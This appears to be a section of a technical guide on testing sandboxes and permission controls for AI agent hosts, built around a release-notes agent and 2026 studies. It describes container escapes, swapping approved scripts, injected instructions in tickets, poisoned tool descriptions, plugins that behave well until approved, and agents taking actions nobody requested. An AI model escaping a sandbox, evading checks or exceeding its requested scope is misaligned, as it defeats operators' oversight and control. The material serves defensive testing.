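Checks for *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) revealed that the first process in the sandbox had inherited a model provider's key from the program that launched it. The researchers fixed this before the main experiment. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes a test that runs before the model starts work. The test checks that the container cannot look up network names, connect directly to the outside or control Docker, and it stops the run if any check fails.

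The context test is harder when a model chooses the calls. Two runs can differ by chance, so the tester has to compare many runs with the instruction and many without it. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026; not the Jing of the five-boundary survey) had three models judge the same commands five times each, and the repeated answers agreed only 48.7–71.3% of the time, even at the least random setting. In the release-notes agent, ordinary code makes the calls, so they should match exactly.

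For the failure test, a tool like MCP-Injector can also delay or corrupt replies.

### Why each test needs a paired check

A host that refuses every call would pass almost all of these tests, so each one needs a legitimate task that must still succeed. The test suite in Zhu and Wang's *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) includes eight harmless cases alongside 32 unsafe ones. In one harmless case, a skill's dependency has changed but the user has approved the new version, and a host that blocks the update fails the suite. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) similarly requires that an agent cannot read a planted file but can still do its work.

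Paired checks also measure how often the protection wrongly blocks ordinary tasks. Jing tested a system that reviews an agent's commands and then runs them in a sandbox. In a partly simulated test, the system wrongly blocked six of 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%) because its policy allowed writing to temporary folders but the sandbox did not.

Each attack also needs a control run with the protection off, on a disposable machine. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the sandbox doesn't show that the sandbox stopped it. Jing compared 88 attacks with the sandbox on and off, and 45 worked only with it off. The other 43 had the same outcome in both runs, so they gave no evidence that the sandbox helped. Jing's tests on the real sandbox also found a flaw. The sandbox blocked deletions outside the working folder on the same drive but allowed one on another drive.

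### Faults that passing tests missed

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) presents a container system for running coding agents. AI agents wrote the system and its escape tests, and separate AI agents then looked for faults the tests had missed.

| Version | Escape tests passed | High-severity faults found anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 of 52 | 4 |
| 2 | 60 of 60 | 4 |
| 3 | 98 of 98 | 1 |
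| 7 (final) | 200 of 200 | 0 |

All nine faults involved something the host shared with the container, and none was an escape from the container itself. In one version, the host's cleanup program followed links that the agent had planted, and in another, the model server fetched web addresses named in requests. Nguyen fixed these by giving each job a fresh container and filtering its requests to the model.

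For the file server, the tester should therefore also check what the host does with the draft after the server saves it, including copying, opening and deleting it. Someone other than the developers should write some of the tests, because people tend to test for the attacks they have already thought of.

### When to repeat the tests

A test result applies only to the versions the operator tested, because a plugin update brings new code and a host update can change which processes the sandbox covers. Nguyen's system starts a run only if eight stored hashes of its code, settings and model files still match.

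A new model is also a reason to retest, even if no plugin has changed, because it may easily find a mistake in a container's settings that an older model missed. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, report that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, has saturated SandboxEscapeBench, their container-escape benchmark.

The operator should rerun the whole set of tests after each change, because a change to one boundary can break another. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) applies this rule to agents that modify themselves. Its harness replays every test case after a change and rejects the change if any earlier result gets clearly worse, even if others improve. This catches only the regressions that the test cases cover.

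The tests can also break. Jing measured how often the system failed closed when its policy file or log was missing or damaged. After a code change, the rate fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, but only because one test no longer caused the intended fault. The same kind of mistake could hide a real fault. To guard against this, Zhu and Wang disabled one protection at a time and confirmed that the resulting unsafe action showed up in all six cases.

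### Reading a clean result

Suppose that 300 attacks all fail. If each attack had an independent chance *p* of success, the probability of seeing no breach in *n* trials would be

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each trial has a 1% chance of a breach, the chance of seeing no breaches in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%. A higher breach rate would make that result even less likely, so a tester who sees no breaches can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the exact minimum at 299 trials. The rule of three approximates the upper limit as 3/n, where n is the number of trials without a breach.

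A rate just under 1% may still be too high. At that rate, an agent that faced 50 such attacks a day would have a breach about every two days. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a breach. By the same arithmetic, if 20 legitimate tasks all succeed in the paired checks, the host could still be refusing up to 14% of such tasks.

The trials must also be independent. Repeating one attack 300 times against a sandbox that always responds the same way adds little to trying it once. *Agent libOS* (2026) reports no unauthorised effects and no false denials, each out of 119. The 119 effects came from 33 tasks, so the rule of three would overstate the evidence, and the paper limits the result to the cases it checked.

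A few well-chosen attacks can provide more evidence than many weak ones. In an example based on Kaur's figures, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against a faulty boundary and 10% of the time against a sound one. One failed attack then multiplies the odds that the boundary is sound by nine. An attack that succeeds equally often against both provides no evidence about the boundary, however high its success rate.

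The 1% limit covers only attacks like those in the test. It says nothing about an attacker who studies the defence and changes method, or who waits. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, analyses an attacker who behaves normally until approval. If a test approves 95% of honest plugins, it also approves 95% of malicious ones that behave identically during the test. If such a plugin then does harm in 90% of the next 100 unmonitored runs, the expected number of harmful runs is

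0.95 × 0.9 × 100 ≈ 86.

A stricter test before approval reduces this number only if it also rejects more honest plugins, but monitoring after approval can reduce it too. In one of Singh's experiments, a monitor that could withdraw permission cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities, although the agent also carried out fewer tasks. The release-notes team should therefore keep the sandboxes and call logs running even for plugins that do well in testing.

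### Changes between a check and an action

A host can check something correctly and still act on a different version if it changes after the check. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. In the first version of Jing's system, an agent could get approval for a script, replace the script and run the replacement. In an end-to-end test, two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file. Jing fixed this by tying each approval to a hash of the file and checking the hash again just before running it, after which none of the seven ran. Each approval also works only once.

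Zhu and Wang's test suite shows why the timing of checks matters. Checking a skill and its dependencies only at load time let through 20 of the 32 unsafe cases. A fuller check of both the skill and the intended action during preparation let through eight, and repeating that full check immediately before the action let through none. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases to illustrate these differences, so the numbers don't estimate real attack rates.

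The gap can also fall between two tool calls. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) found that 56 of 66 ordinary agent tasks included a step that relied on something an earlier step had read. Combining the two calls into one cut the gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 seconds, but all the paper's defences together reduced the share of runs containing such a fault only from 12% to 8%. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes a narrower case, in which a web page changes after a browser agent chooses where to click but before it clicks.

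In the release-notes agent, the riskiest gap is between the developer's approval and publication, when the file server could change the draft. The host should store a hash of the approved text and publish the draft only if its hash still matches.

### What published evaluations leave uncompared

Rashidi's July 2026 review covered five papers on isolation and six on access control, and found that none tested its design against one from the other group. IsolateGPT and AgentBound, for example, were tested against different attacks, so their results cannot show which system protects better or whether an operator should combine them. Jing's later experiment partly fills this gap by testing one system with and without a sandbox. Command checks alone reduced the attack success rate from 98.3% to 30.8%, and adding a sandbox, again partly simulated, reduced it to 7.7%.

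Rashidi identifies four other gaps:

- One study found that 69.0–98.6% of 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands were easy to bypass, depending on the type of bypass. None of the papers on isolation or access control tested its own defence against those bypasses.
- Researchers study check-to-use faults and poisoned MCP tool descriptions separately, although in both cases software trusts an old check. A defence against one might work against the other.
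- Every enforcement design assumes that the person who wrote the policy made no mistakes.
- Agents sometimes take permitted actions that nobody requested. In one benchmark, removing a sentence about the task's scope raised Claude Code's rate from 0.0% to 17.1%. No access-control paper tested whether its design would stop such actions.

Rashidi's search was not exhaustive, so some of these comparisons may exist elsewhere. Still, developers could make their systems much easier to compare by using the same model, tasks and attacks, and reporting:

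- the share of attacks that succeed, counting only those that work with the defence off
- the share of legitimate tasks completed, with the number of false refusals and requests for approval
- the results when the attacker knows the defence and can adapt
- the share of changes between check and action that get through
- the share of work that continues after one plugin fails
- the added time and cost, and the variation between repeated runs.

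Rashidi suggests SandboxEscapeBench as a shared test of isolation. It may be more useful for this now that a model has saturated it, because if that model succeeds less often after someone adds a defence, the defence is probably the reason.

### Checklist for the release-notes agent

The team should run this list on a test copy of the ticket system, with fake secrets, and record the version of every plugin, the host, the sandbox and the model. The team should repeat the list whenever any of these changes or the web-fetch service's approval expires.

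| Part | Must not happen | Must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a project | A project command runs, or the host sends a request, before the developer accepts | The approved plugins start after the developer accepts |
| Lock record | A plugin starts with an altered file, or the model reads an unapproved description | Unchanged plugins load, and so does a newly approved update |
| Ticket tool | It reads the repository, finds another plugin's key or reaches an undeclared host | It returns every ticket for a release that fills more than one page of results |
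| File server | It reads the fake secret in `config/internal`, writes outside the draft folder or reaches the network | It reads the change log and saves a draft |
| Web-fetch service | The host sends it an address that is not in the change log | It returns the public pages that the change log cites |
| House-style skill | Its checking script changes the draft or reaches the network | The script reports a deliberate style error and passes a correct draft |
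| Separate contexts | An instruction in one ticket changes a tool call or another ticket's summary | The ticket's real content reaches the notes |
| Failures | One dead plugin stops the others, a call runs without its sandbox, or a lost reply leads to a duplicate comment | The run finishes normally once the plugin or sandbox is back |
| Publishing | The host publishes a draft that changed after approval | The host publishes the approved draft |
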